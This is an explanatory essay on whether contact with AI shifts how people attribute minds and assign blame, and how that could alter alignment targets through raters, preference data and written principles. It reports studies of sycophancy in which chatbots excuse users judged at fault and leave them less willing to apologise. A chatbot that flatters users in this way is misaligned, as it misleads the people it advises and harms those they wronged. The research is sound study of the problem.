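# Does exposure to AI change how people understand minds and responsibility, and so change what AI should be aligned to?

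## Folk psychology, the alignment target and how one could move the other

Folk psychology is the everyday way of explaining and judging people by their beliefs, desires, feelings, intentions and choices. Someone who says that a friend cancelled dinner because she was upset, and that she should have called, is using it to explain and to blame. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on the same habits of judgment when they decide how a system should behave, because they work largely from what people approve of. Contact with AI may be changing those habits, which may in turn change what developers build AI to follow.

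When a company trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its replies, the raters' views about blame affect what the chatbot tells later users. For example, a man who has passed on a friend's secret, and whose friend has stopped answering his messages, might ask a chatbot whether he is to blame. One reply might say that he broke a promise and owes an apology, and another that he was under strain, meant no harm and should not be hard on himself. The company asks paid raters which reply is better. It then uses a reward model, a program that learns to predict the raters' choices, to train the chatbot to give the kind of reply they prefer.

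Chatbots tend to excuse the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged every writer to be at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In a follow-up experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering chatbot or a less flattering one. Those who used the flattering one rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers higher in quality and were more inclined to use it again.

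That experiment compares two chatbots, so it measures the effect of flattery rather than the effect of using AI. In a companion study, telling participants that the reply came from a human made no significant difference to their judgments. The participants also answered right after a single exchange about a single quarrel. They may have excused their own behavior without changing how they think about minds and responsibility.

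### The two terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) gives "commonsense psychology", "belief-desire psychology" and "the intentional stance" as other names for folk psychology. Some philosophers limit the term to beliefs and desires, but the wider sense, which also includes feelings and free choice, is the one that matters for blame. Many philosophers think moral and legal practice depends on folk psychology. To distinguish murder from an accident, for example, a court has to ask what the defendant intended.

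How easily AI could change folk psychology depends on what folk psychology is, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about that. Some think each child builds a theory of minds and revises it on evidence, which would include encounters with talking machines. Others describe an inherited mental module, a specialized mechanism that works without drawing on the rest of what a person knows. If they are right, reading about neural networks would barely change it. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has proposed that people learn folk psychology from their culture, much as they learn to read, so people in a culture full of talking machines might learn it differently.

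An alignment target is what developers intend an AI system to follow, such as preferences, values, norms or a written set of principles. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for data that developers can turn into a score that a model is trained to maximize.

The raters in the example supply *rated preferences*. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that an outsider could sway such raters with bribes or, less directly, by shifting the political climate. A slow change in how people think about blame would also sway raters indirectly, even if nobody intended it.

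With *inferred values*, developers watch what people choose and work backward to what they must care about. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the usual assumption, which developers also apply to explicit ratings:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The probability that a person makes choice c rises with its expected utility, E[U(c)], which is how much the person can expect to value the result. The number β measures how consistently people pick what they value more. When β is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they get closer to always choosing the option they value most. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that modeling choice this way treats preferences as static, so it is unclear what alignment with a person means once their preferences change. They would rather have the people affected negotiate norms suited to a system's role, such as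 those of a good assistant, and align the system with those norms.

*Written principles* are set out in a document, often called a constitution. A language model judges sample answers against it, and developers use those judgments in training. A panel of experts can write the document, or members of the public can propose and vote on its clauses. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that such principles are vague. A vague clause, such as one that tells a chatbot to "encourage people to take responsibility", could also come to mean something else without anyone editing it.

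### Four kinds of exposure

"Exposure to AI" covers experiences that have little in common. A person may *use* AI, like the man with the guilty conscience. Software may *judge or predict* how a person will perform in a job they have applied for. Others only *read about* AI, in a news story or in the short text that opens a psychology experiment. And some *adopt its vocabulary* for human thought, saying that a colleague is "hallucinating" or that they themselves were "trained" to say sorry.

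*LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) is named for the mistaken belief that human thinking works like a large language model. Capraro expects this belief to spread because people infer similar minds from similar speech by analogy, and because AI terms are becoming common metaphors. One consequence he fears is that people will see one another less as agents. If an apology is merely output that follows from earlier input, what someone intended or neglected starts to seem irrelevant. He says that these are hypotheses and that there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has.

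In ordinary life the four kinds of exposure occur together, since heavy users also read about AI and pick up its jargon. Experiments can separate them, but the findings are limited to the exposure tested. For example, a study in which people spend five minutes reading an article about clever machines supports no conclusion about a year of daily use.

### A chain of five links

The full claim is that people's contact with AI changes how later AI systems behave, and it depends on five things being true. If each had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be only about 17%, which is a good reason to test each one separately.

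| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exposure changes the mind people attribute to AI | People whom researchers assign at random to use AI come to rate its capacity to plan or to feel differently from people who do not | A large study finds no difference worth caring about |
| 2. That changes the mind they attribute to people or to themselves | Altering how people see AI, and nothing else, shifts their ratings of humans | People revise their view of AI and leave humans where they were |
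| 3. That changes judgments of agency and responsibility | People assign different blame or punishment for the same act | Ratings of minds move but verdicts on cases do not |
| 4. The change lasts and spreads | The shift is still there months later, and appears in other topics and other people | It fades within days or stays inside one task |
| 5. It enters the alignment target | Raters or drafters with changed judgments make different choices, and the trained system behaves differently | Rating guidelines or other training data swamp the difference |

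Links 2 and 3 are the hardest to establish, because two attitudes can change together without either causing the other. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) reviews studies in which people who perceived more agency in an AI system felt less agency themselves, even though their actual control had not changed, and tended to shift blame onto the system. This pattern fits the chain, but it would fit equally well if a feeling of lost control came first and led people to see the machine as in charge.

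If one link in the chain fails, exposure to AI could still change the alignment target by a route that doesn't depend on that link. Capraro's route hardly needs the first link, since someone can start calling memories "training data" without changing their opinion about what machines feel. The flattering chatbot bypasses both links about minds because it directly affects how guilty a person feels. But if people's judgments of responsibility can't be changed, no route that depends on changing them will work, even if their view of AI changes.

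Changes in how people judge minds and responsibility might reach AI less through raters than through the human writing and sample answers that a model learns from earlier. This inference rests on studies of flattery in language models. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three collections of human preference data. The answers people preferred offered more emotional validation and used less direct language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traced three openly documented models through their training and found that flattery was largely present before any preference ratings were used. The rating stage increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

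### What might change, and what might only seem to

Raters in 2030 might choose the excusing reply more often than raters did in 2024 for any of three reasons. Their factual beliefs may have changed, so that they think, for instance, that a person under strain has less control over what he says than people used to suppose. Their concept of responsibility may have changed, so that "responsible" means little more than "caused it" and no longer implies that the man knew better and could have kept quiet. Or their values may have changed, so that they still agree he knew better and use the word as before, but now care less about holding people to account than about sparing their feelings.

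How to respond depends on which of these has happened. Evidence can correct a false belief. If a concept has changed, the same word means one thing in the old principles and another to new raters, so someone has to translate. If a value has changed, no fact will settle whether AI should follow it. Researchers can try to separate the three by asking people first whether the man could have kept the secret (belief), then what the word covers when everyone agrees on the facts (concept), and then how much comfort they would trade for an honest reckoning (value).

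Ratings can also change when beliefs, concepts and values stay the same. Medical researchers see this in quality-of-life questionnaires. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then has renal colic, which changes their idea of the worst pain imaginable. They now rate the same back pain at 3. Similarly, someone who has just watched a chatbot plan a holiday in seconds might lower their rating of people's "capacity to plan" from 6 to 5 without thinking they plan any worse than before.

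Vanier and colleagues call this recalibration, and they list it beside redefining the thing measured and reordering what matters within it. All three get in the way of a doctor who wants to know whether a treatment worked. But someone asking whether human values are changing is looking for new definitions and new orders of importance, so only recalibration is noise. One remedy comes from a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a program designed to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterward, yet said in interviews that the program had helped. The researchers proposed asking people, at the end, to rate again how they had been at the start, so that both ratings would use the same standard. This relies on memory, and people who expect to have improved tend to recall their earlier selves as worse than they were.

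Choosing between two replies involves no scale, but it has a similar problem. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the reply that holds the man responsible. In the choice formula above, β times the gap in expected utility between the two replies is then 0.41. If the share falls to 55%, the product falls by about half, to 0.20. Raters may now see half as much difference in worth between the replies, or they may just be choosing less carefully. The percentages alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

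### How to read the experiments

Most of the evidence on these links comes from psychology experiments, and a made-up example shows the terms they use. Researchers randomly assign 100 people to take their personal problems to a chatbot for two weeks and another 100 not to. Everyone then reads about the man and the secret and rates his blame from 1 to 7. The chatbot users' ratings average 4.7 and the others' average 5.0. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread, is 1.5 within each group.

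The *standardized effect size*, written d, is the difference between the groups divided by that spread, which here is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. About 56% of the time, a randomly chosen non-user would blame the man more than a randomly chosen user would. If the groups didn't differ, the figure would be 50%. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls these values arbitrary and adds that an effect of 0.1 on suicide rates would matter a great deal. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* gives lower benchmarks of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65, based on results in social psychology.

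Preregistration means that researchers publicly post their design and analysis plan before they see any results, then report every analysis they planned. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* describes these as the key features of preregistration. Without such a plan, the team might have asked six questions about blame and published only the one where answers changed. If each question has a 5% chance of a false alarm, six independent questions have a 26% chance of at least one.

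A *demand effect* is a change in answers that arises because participants guess what the experimenter expects. People who are asked about blame after two weeks with a chatbot can easily guess what the study is testing. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) tested for such effects by telling some of their 2,252 participants what result the researchers expected. One of the tasks was a moral dilemma about a veterinarian who infects animals for research. The hints changed what people believed the study was about, but hints toward the expected result shifted answers by only 0.07 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero. An earlier meta-analysis, mostly of studies done in person, had put the figure at 0.21. Demand effects could therefore explain all of the imaginary result if the study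 took place in a laboratory, but probably less of it if the study took place online.

*Replication* means testing the same claim again with new evidence. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers attempts to repeat 274 findings from 164 papers. About 49% of the papers held up by the usual test, which is a statistically significant result in the original direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, which for two equal groups corresponds to a fall in d from roughly 0.5 to 0.2. *Evaluation of replication success* notes that researchers have no agreed standard of success, and 13 different criteria gave rates from 29% to 75% for the same project. Whichever criterion is used, a single striking experiment about AI and blame deserves less confidence until someone repeats it.

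A null result needs the same care. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the imaginary d of 0.2 runs from about −0.08 to 0.48. It includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but it also includes an effect of nearly half a standard deviation. The team would need about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2. To show that an effect is negligible, *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025) recommends an equivalence test, in which researchers name the smallest effect they would care about and check whether the data rule out anything larger. Without this step, a study that finds no significant effect may not have shown that a link in the chain is absent.

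## How much mind people attribute to AI, and how use changes it

People rate today's AI systems as fairly good at thinking and planning but barely able to feel. A short video or a paragraph of description can change those ratings within minutes. The evidence that using AI changes them is much weaker. In 2026, about 17% of Americans thought some existing AI was sentient (able to feel), almost the same share as in 2021, before ChatGPT came out.

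### How researchers measure a perceived mind

Most of this work builds on *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), a survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. It covered 13 characters, including a baby, an adult man, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot with a movable face. For each of 18 capacities, such as feeling pain, participants compared the characters in 78 pairs, judging on a five-point scale which of the two was more capable of it.

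The researchers averaged the answers to give each character a score on each capacity, then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of ratings that rise and fall together. Characters that scored high on pain also scored high on hunger, fear and joy, a group the researchers named *experience*. Self-control, planning, memory, communication and a sense of right and wrong formed another group, which they named *agency*. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation and agency for 8%. The baby and the dog scored high on experience and low on agency, while God scored high on agency and low on experience. Kismet scored moderately on agency and almost zero on experience.

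Participants were more willing to punish characters they saw as high in agency, and more reluctant to harm characters they saw as high in experience.

Other psychologists dispute that there are two dimensions. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (2017), Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman had participants rate single entities, such as a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. They found three groups of capacities: body (hunger, pain), heart (guilt, pride) and mind (memory, perception). Bertram Malle, in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (2019), also found three groups, but his were feelings, moral and social capacities, and capacities for dealing with the world, such as perceiving and communicating.

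Part of the disagreement comes from differences in method. When a study compares average ratings of 13 very different characters, hunger and pride can look like one thing, because people attribute both to humans and neither to robots or the dead. When everyone rates the same robot, ratings of hunger and pride can vary separately.

The number of dimensions a study measures affects what it can detect about chatbots. People might attribute more guilt and pride to a chatbot that sounds caring but still no hunger, and a single experience score would blur that change. Gray's agency dimension similarly combines holding a conversation with knowing right from wrong. Malle puts these in separate groups, and knowing right from wrong matters far more to a court.

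### What people attribute to language models

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults in the summer of 2024 to rate how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, from 1 to 100. The ten states related to intelligence averaged 59, and the ten related to experience averaged 12. The robot Kismet had much the same lopsided profile. The intelligence list covers planning, deciding and reasoning but not self-control or right and wrong, so a score of 59 does not show that people think they could blame ChatGPT.

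Figures for consciousness appear higher. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 US adults a single question in mid-2023. On a scale from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100, 67% chose a number above 1. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* used the same scale and found that 74% of 1,736 people in Poland chose a number above 1.

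Live Science's headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, overstates the American answers, because its majority includes anyone who picked even 2 out of 100. When Colombatto and Fleming repeated the question in the 2024 study with Birch, 57% answered above 1, but the median answer was 6, so half of the participants placed ChatGPT at or very near the bottom of the scale.

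A smaller share of people attribute sentience to AI when the options are yes, no and not sure. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organization, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports its results for a nationally representative sample of 1,099 US adults in late 2024. Seventeen percent said that sentient robots or AIs already exist, 45% said they do not, and 38% were not sure. Many of those who were not sure would probably choose a low number above 1 on the consciousness scale, and so would count as attributing some consciousness to ChatGPT. The AIMS question also covers all robots and AIs. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024), which uses earlier waves of the survey, found that people attributed less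 mind to language models than to AI in general.

*Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports another survey, of 500 US users of language models in January 2025. About 39% said that the model they used most acts, at least some of the time, as if it can think and reason, and 40% said that it acts as if it understands them. Only 25% said that it acts as if it makes moral judgments, and 11% that it seems to express sadness. Malle's version of the dimensions would predict the gap between reasoning and moral judgment. But these questions were about how the model seems to behave, so a user could agree with all four statements and still think that the model has no mind.

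Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) has the newest figures. The share of Americans who think some current AI is sentient was 18% in 2021 and 17% in 2026, a difference within the margin of error. More people saw AI as having emotions and feelings in 2023, after the first popular chatbots launched, than in 2021, but the number had returned to its 2021 level by 2026. By then, people also felt less socially connected to AI.

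Use grew substantially over the same years. In January 2025, 52% of US adults said they had ever used a language model. By May 2026, 65% had used one in the past week (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*).

If using AI steadily led people to see more mind in it, these ratings should have risen. Answers to Colombatto's question also suggest a decline, since the share who ruled out consciousness rose from 33% to 43% in 13 months, although the later study included an extra task. But a national average can hide opposite changes, because use might raise some people's ratings while news coverage lowers others'.

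### Whether contact causes the attribution

People who use AI more tend to see more mind in it. Colombatto and Fleming found that consciousness ratings rose with how often people used AI tools. In Rainie's survey, 82% of those who regularly talk aloud with a model said it acts as if it understands them, compared with 53% of those who never do. Both results are correlations. People who already see a mind in AI have more reason to chat with it, and those who regularly talk aloud with a model were also younger and less educated than other users.

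A comparison within AIMS shows how unreliable such correlations can be. In 2024 the survey also included 1,510 people from Prolific, a site for recruiting paid research participants. About 64% of them had talked with an AI, compared with 29% of the representative sample. Yet only 11% of the Prolific sample thought that sentient AI exists, and the sample scored lower on an index of perceived mind (40.6, against 45.6). Among individuals, though, those who read or watched more about AI attributed more mind to it. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis attribute most of the gap between the samples to factors they did not measure. Many experiments on this subject recruit from Prolific, so they may underestimate how much mind the wider population attributes to AI.

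Only a few studies have randomly assigned whether or when people have contact with AI. The 2024 study of ChatGPT includes one such test. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had more or fewer people, and saw advice that they believed came from ChatGPT. The researchers randomized whether participants did this before or after rating ChatGPT's mental capacities. Those who had already seen the advice rated ChatGPT's consciousness at 24 on average, compared with 19 for the others, a standardized effect of 0.20. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers had not planned the comparison. Their Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well each hypothesis predicts the data, slightly favored no difference. The contact was also minimal, since the supposed advice was just the name of a country.

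Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier work in which reading as few as three answers from a language model led people to attribute greater mental capacities to it. The national trend could still be flat if first contact impresses people and the impression fades with familiarity. The AIMS ratings of AI's feelings rose and then fell, which fits that explanation, but nobody seems to have followed the same users long enough to test it.

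Longer conversations have not obviously had a larger effect. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited people at fairs, shops and a museum to talk for 15 minutes with "Jackie", a character on the companion app Replika. Afterward, participants attributed about as much experience, or capacity to feel, to Jackie (2.29 on a seven-point scale) as they had attributed to AI in general before the conversation (2.31). They rated agency at 3.92 for Jackie and 4.24 for AI in general. Everyone had the conversation, so there is no comparison group, and the ratings before and after concern different things.

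Exposure may affect some people more than others, which is the subject of Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026), in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models*. A related result appears in Jacobs's doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs* (2025). Lonelier people attributed more experience to language models but not more agency, and the strength of the relation depended on how much contact they had already had. Loneliness is not something an experimenter can hand out at random, so this too is a correlation. It does suggest that an average across all users could miss a substantial change among those who turn to a chatbot for company. (Jacobs also found that exposure changed how people rated their own minds, which belongs to the next links in the chain.)

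There is stronger evidence that reading or watching material about AI changes how much mind people attribute to it than that using AI does. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch one of three videos or none. Each video lasted under five minutes and had the same introduction, narrator and style. One explained language models as machines, one as tools, and one as possible companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated the models on 40 capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than every other group, and the result replicated nine months later in a new experiment with 604 people.

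The machine and tool videos had no detectable effect on these ratings, so telling people how a language model works may do little to reduce how much mind they attribute to it. But with about 116 people in each group, the study was too small to rule out effects of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation. The companion result may partly reflect participants repeating what they had just heard, because the video told them that language models could have intentions and they were then asked whether language models do.

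In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) from sentience (the capacity to feel). In four preregistered experiments, 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient increased how much mind people attributed to it overall, and their moral concern for AI, more than describing it as autonomous did. Autonomy made AI seem more threatening. People also inferred autonomy from sentience more readily than sentience from autonomy. Talking about its feelings might therefore make a chatbot seem more autonomous, while booking flights unaided would do less to make software seem sentient.

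A system's appearance and speech also affect how much mind people attribute to it. In *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, Guingrich and Graziano (2024) describe an experiment that showed 134 German speakers either a text chatbot or a robot with a woman's face. Participants attributed more mind to the robot, whether the researchers had told them that it ran on a simple algorithm or on a complex one capable of empathy. *AI models as consciousness attributors* summarizes a survey in which emotional expression and self-reflection did more than apparent knowledge to make a language model seem conscious. The same cue sometimes raised one person's rating and lowered another's. Companies decide how much their chatbots talk about feelings, so a product update could raise or lower national ratings without any change in what people think a mind is.

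### Belief or a manner of speaking

People who rate a chatbot's "intentions" at 4 out of 7 may be speaking figuratively, like a driver who says that the car doesn't want to start. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users regularly ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they themselves say have none. They did so most reliably when a system produced language and responded to what they said.

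Ratings of inanimate objects help show how much a mind rating means. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, participants played against a human, a computer and a roulette wheel, then rated the mind of each. The computer scored about midway between the human and the wheel on agency. On experience, the computer and the wheel got the same score, about a quarter of the human's. The computer was not a chatbot, but the result suggests that people may give any object a low score for experience when a questionnaire requires a number.

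Guingrich and Graziano also describe an experiment by Banks that compared what people say about a machine's mind with how they explain its behavior. The experiment had 469 participants and used four agents, three AIs and one human, all named Ray. Participants read about situations such as Ray telling a white lie, and explained what Ray had done. They often explained the humanlike AIs' behavior by what Ray thought or wanted, but doing so did not correlate with saying, when asked directly, that Ray had a mind.

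People may use mental language as a convenient shorthand, without believing that the machine has a mind. Guingrich and Graziano instead favor the view that people attribute minds automatically and are not always aware of it, so their denials are a poor guide to how they will treat the machine. The experiment cannot settle which is right, because participants had nothing at stake when explaining the machine's behavior, just as they had nothing at stake when denying it a mind.

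People's behavior is a better test of whether they believe their ratings, and the results differ for agency and experience. In the study with the country questions, people who rated ChatGPT higher on intelligence were much more likely to change their answers on its advice, so they seem to act on that belief. People who rated it higher on consciousness tended to say they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but were slightly less likely to take its advice (−0.10). The consciousness ratings may still be sincere, since being conscious would not necessarily make an adviser know more about facts such as Colombia's population.

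A fairer test would be whether people who attribute feelings to a machine make an effort to spare its feelings. In the closest study in Guingrich and Graziano's review, a robot asked 48 people in a laboratory for help tidying a room. Those who rated the robot higher on agency helped it sooner, but the study was small and correlational, and the result again concerns agency, not experience. Ratings of experience are therefore weaker evidence that exposure has changed people's beliefs about machines, even when an experiment changes those ratings.

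## Whether humanlike machines make people seem less human

In Kim and McGill's *AI-induced dehumanization* (2024), people rated others as slightly less human after seeing a machine that seemed to have feelings than after seeing one that seemed to have none. They also became slightly more willing to accept poor conditions for workers. But all five main experiments compared one AI with another, so they do not show whether seeing AI lowers people's view of humans compared with seeing no AI. Psychologists also disagree about what such ratings measure, because someone who calls strangers cold and shallow may just have a low opinion of them without seeing them as less human.

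### How researchers measure denied humanness

Most psychologists who study dehumanization look at mild cases, in which someone sees a person or group as less human than others but still as people. Nick Haslam's *Dehumanization* (2006) describes two forms. In the animalistic form, people see others as lacking the qualities that separate humans from animals. In the mechanistic form, they see others as lacking the qualities that make up human nature, and so as similar to objects or automata.

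Harriet Over, in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2021), explains how Haslam and colleagues arrived at these qualities. They gave people a list of attributes and asked which ones humans have and other species lack. People chose civility, refinement, moral sensibility, rationality and maturity. When asked which attributes are characteristic of humans, people chose emotional responsiveness, warmth, openness, agency and depth. The first set roughly matches the agency dimension of mind perception and the second roughly matches experience, although Haslam includes "agency" in the second set, among the qualities that machines lack.

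Kim and McGill measured dehumanization with a common eight-statement scale, listed in the supplement to *AI-induced dehumanization*. Participants think of a stranger on the street and rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree that this person would be, for example, "refined and cultured" or "mechanical and cold, like a robot". Four statements concern the animalistic form of dehumanization and four the mechanistic form. The researchers reverse the scores for the flattering statements and average all eight, so a higher score means more dehumanization.

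Psychologists care about these scores because they suspect that seeing people as less human leads to mistreating them. On this account, sympathy normally keeps people from harming one another, but it weakens when someone seems less human. Over points out that the laboratory evidence is typically correlational. In a study by Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), for example, people who attributed less capacity for planning, love and pain to sweatshop workers were more willing to endorse sweatshop labor. The causation could also run the other way, if people who want cheap clothes persuade themselves that the workers feel little.

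### Whether the ratings measure dislike

Over's main objection to the scales is that they leave out the bad qualities that only humans have. It would be odd to call a dog or a toaster spiteful or disloyal. She predicts that if Haslam had asked how humans differ from angels, people would have named greed, jealousy and laziness. She also doubts that seeming less human puts anyone in danger. Parents do not think of their babies as refined or mature, yet they are devoted to them. Nazi propaganda called Jews rats, but it also called them criminals and traitors, terms that apply only to humans.

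On this view, people who rate a burglar as cold and unrefined may only be saying that they think badly of him. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (Brennan, Enock and Over, 2024) tested this in six preregistered studies, starting with a replication of the usual result. A hundred people read about five violent criminals, and the less they credited the criminals with traits such as refinement and morality, the harsher the punishment they wanted. The ratings accounted for about 27% of the variation in punishment.

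Later studies in the series added traits that are uniquely human but undesirable, such as arrogance and bitterness. Punishment depended on how desirable the traits that participants saw in the criminals were. If seeing criminals as less human made people harsher, participants who saw them as arrogant and bitter would have been more lenient, because those traits are human. The result was the same when the traits were written into descriptions of prisoners and participants made parole decisions, which makes it less likely that some other difference between participants explains it.

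Experiments on emotions support the same conclusion. One branch of dehumanization research holds that people deny rival groups the emotions they regard as uniquely human, such as guilt and remorse. *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* (Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues, 2025) summarizes Florence Enock and colleagues' objection that guilt and remorse, though unpleasant to feel, make a person look kind. When Enock and colleagues also asked about unkind emotions such as arrogance and contempt, participants attributed more of these to rival groups, whether or not the emotions were unique to humans. In a further study, attributing uniquely human emotions to people was unrelated to helping them once the researchers controlled for kindness. Bunce and colleagues checked 152 earlier studies and found that in 79.6% of them, the uniquely human emotions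 were also kinder than the emotions used for comparison.

Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, had already answered Over's article, calling her target a straw man. They say that psychologists treat dehumanization as a matter of degree and do not claim that it always leads to harm. They add that researchers have taken care to balance good and bad qualities in their lists. They also say that perceived humanness and dislike are only moderately correlated, and that each predicts things the other does not. In their view, a word like "spiteful" mostly expresses condemnation and would be a poor measure of humanness. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020), in *Commentary on Over (2020)*, accept some of Over's points but find her challenges exaggerated.

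On every statement in the eight-statement scale used in the AI experiments, the more human answer is also the more flattering one. A worse score may therefore mean that strangers seem less human or that they seem less nice. Vaes and colleagues say that a balanced list, where the more human answer is not always the more flattering one, could separate humanness from dislike. Earlier researchers had used the same eight statements to argue that people punish criminals harshly because they see them as less than human, a claim that Brennan and colleagues set out to retest.

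Even if the scale does measure humanness, seeing people as less human may increase only certain kinds of harm. Rai and colleagues called their article *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*. Instrumental violence is harm that serves some other end, such as profit, while moral violence is harm that people think the victim deserves. According to Over, Rai and colleagues also showed that reflecting on a person's mental states makes people more willing to harm that person for moral reasons. This makes sense, because blaming someone requires thinking that they knew what they were doing. A change that made people seem less human could therefore make them easier to exploit without increasing how much others blame them, and might even reduce it.

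### How a machine with feelings could lower the rating of humans

In Kim and McGill's explanation, people attribute more mind to a machine that shows signs of emotion. Because people regard feeling as more essential to being human than reasoning, such a machine seems similar enough to humans to affect how they think about humans in general. But they still rate it well below a real person, so including it in their idea of what humans are like lowers their view of humans. Kim and McGill call this *assimilation-induced dehumanization*.

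This reasoning comes from the inclusion/exclusion model, a theory of how one example affects judgments of a whole category. When an example seems typical and moderate, people include it in their idea of the category, and their judgment of the category moves toward it. In a 1992 experiment by Schwarz and Bless, people who had first thought about a politician involved in a scandal trusted politicians in general less. When an example seems extreme or atypical, people exclude it and use it as a standard of comparison, so their judgment moves away from it. For instance, people rate their own athletic ability lower after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan, but higher after comparing themselves with a more moderate sportsman.

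Kim and McGill give no formula, but the idea fits in one. Suppose that someone rates humans at H and a machine at M, and that the machine has a share w in their idea of a typical human. Their new rating of humans is:

(1 − w) · H + w · M

This is lower than H by w · (H − M). With humans at 85, the machine at 40 and a share of 10%, the rating of humans falls by 4.5 points. A machine without feelings scores lower than 40, but it does not lower the rating of humans if people leave it out of the category, because w is then zero. The formula also implies that the effect should fade as machines improve. If people came to rate a machine as fully human, H − M would be zero and the machine could not lower the rating of humans.

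### The five experiments

Kim and McGill preregistered all five experiments and recruited participants on Prolific. The table shows the main results. Each d measures the gap between people who saw the more emotional machine and people who saw the less emotional one.

| What participants saw | People | Rating of humans | Treatment of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot dancing, or the same robot doing parkour | 195 | Not measured | More support for poor treatment of workers after the dance (d = 0.38) |
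| The same two videos, with an ordinary or a superhuman description of the robot | 451 | Ordinary robot: less human after the dance (d = 0.32). Superhuman robot: more human after the dance (d = 0.37) | Not measured |
| An AI therapist, an AI that diagnoses patients, or an AI that summarizes surveys | 651 | Less human after the therapist than after the diagnostic AI (d = 0.17) or the survey AI (d = 0.21) | Not measured |
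| An article saying that AI understands emotions well, or that it does so poorly | 280 | Less human after the favorable article (d = 0.27) | 65% chose an Amazon gift card, against 52% |
| A virtual assistant that responds to customers' feelings, or one that writes summaries | 331 | Human operators less human after the emotional assistant (d = 0.23) | 37% donated a bonus to help such operators, against 50% |

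In the dancing experiment, participants watched a short clip of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour, and read a description of its use in search and rescue. They then rated their support, on a seven-point scale, for three proposals: replacing factory workers' meals with nutritional shakes, housing workers in capsules about the size of a bed, and making warehouse staff wear wristbands that track and steer their movements. Support averaged 3.04 after the dance and 2.64 after the parkour, so both groups opposed the proposals on average. The two groups had equally favorable attitudes toward humans in general, which suggests that the dance did not simply put people in a misanthropic mood.

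Even after watching the robot dance, people attributed little feeling to it, rating its capacity for experience at 1.76 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.45 after the parkour. Ratings of its agency, or capacity for planning and purpose, differed more, averaging 4.30 after the dance and 3.73 after the parkour. The dance video therefore cannot show that perceived feelings, rather than perceived agency, affected people's judgments.

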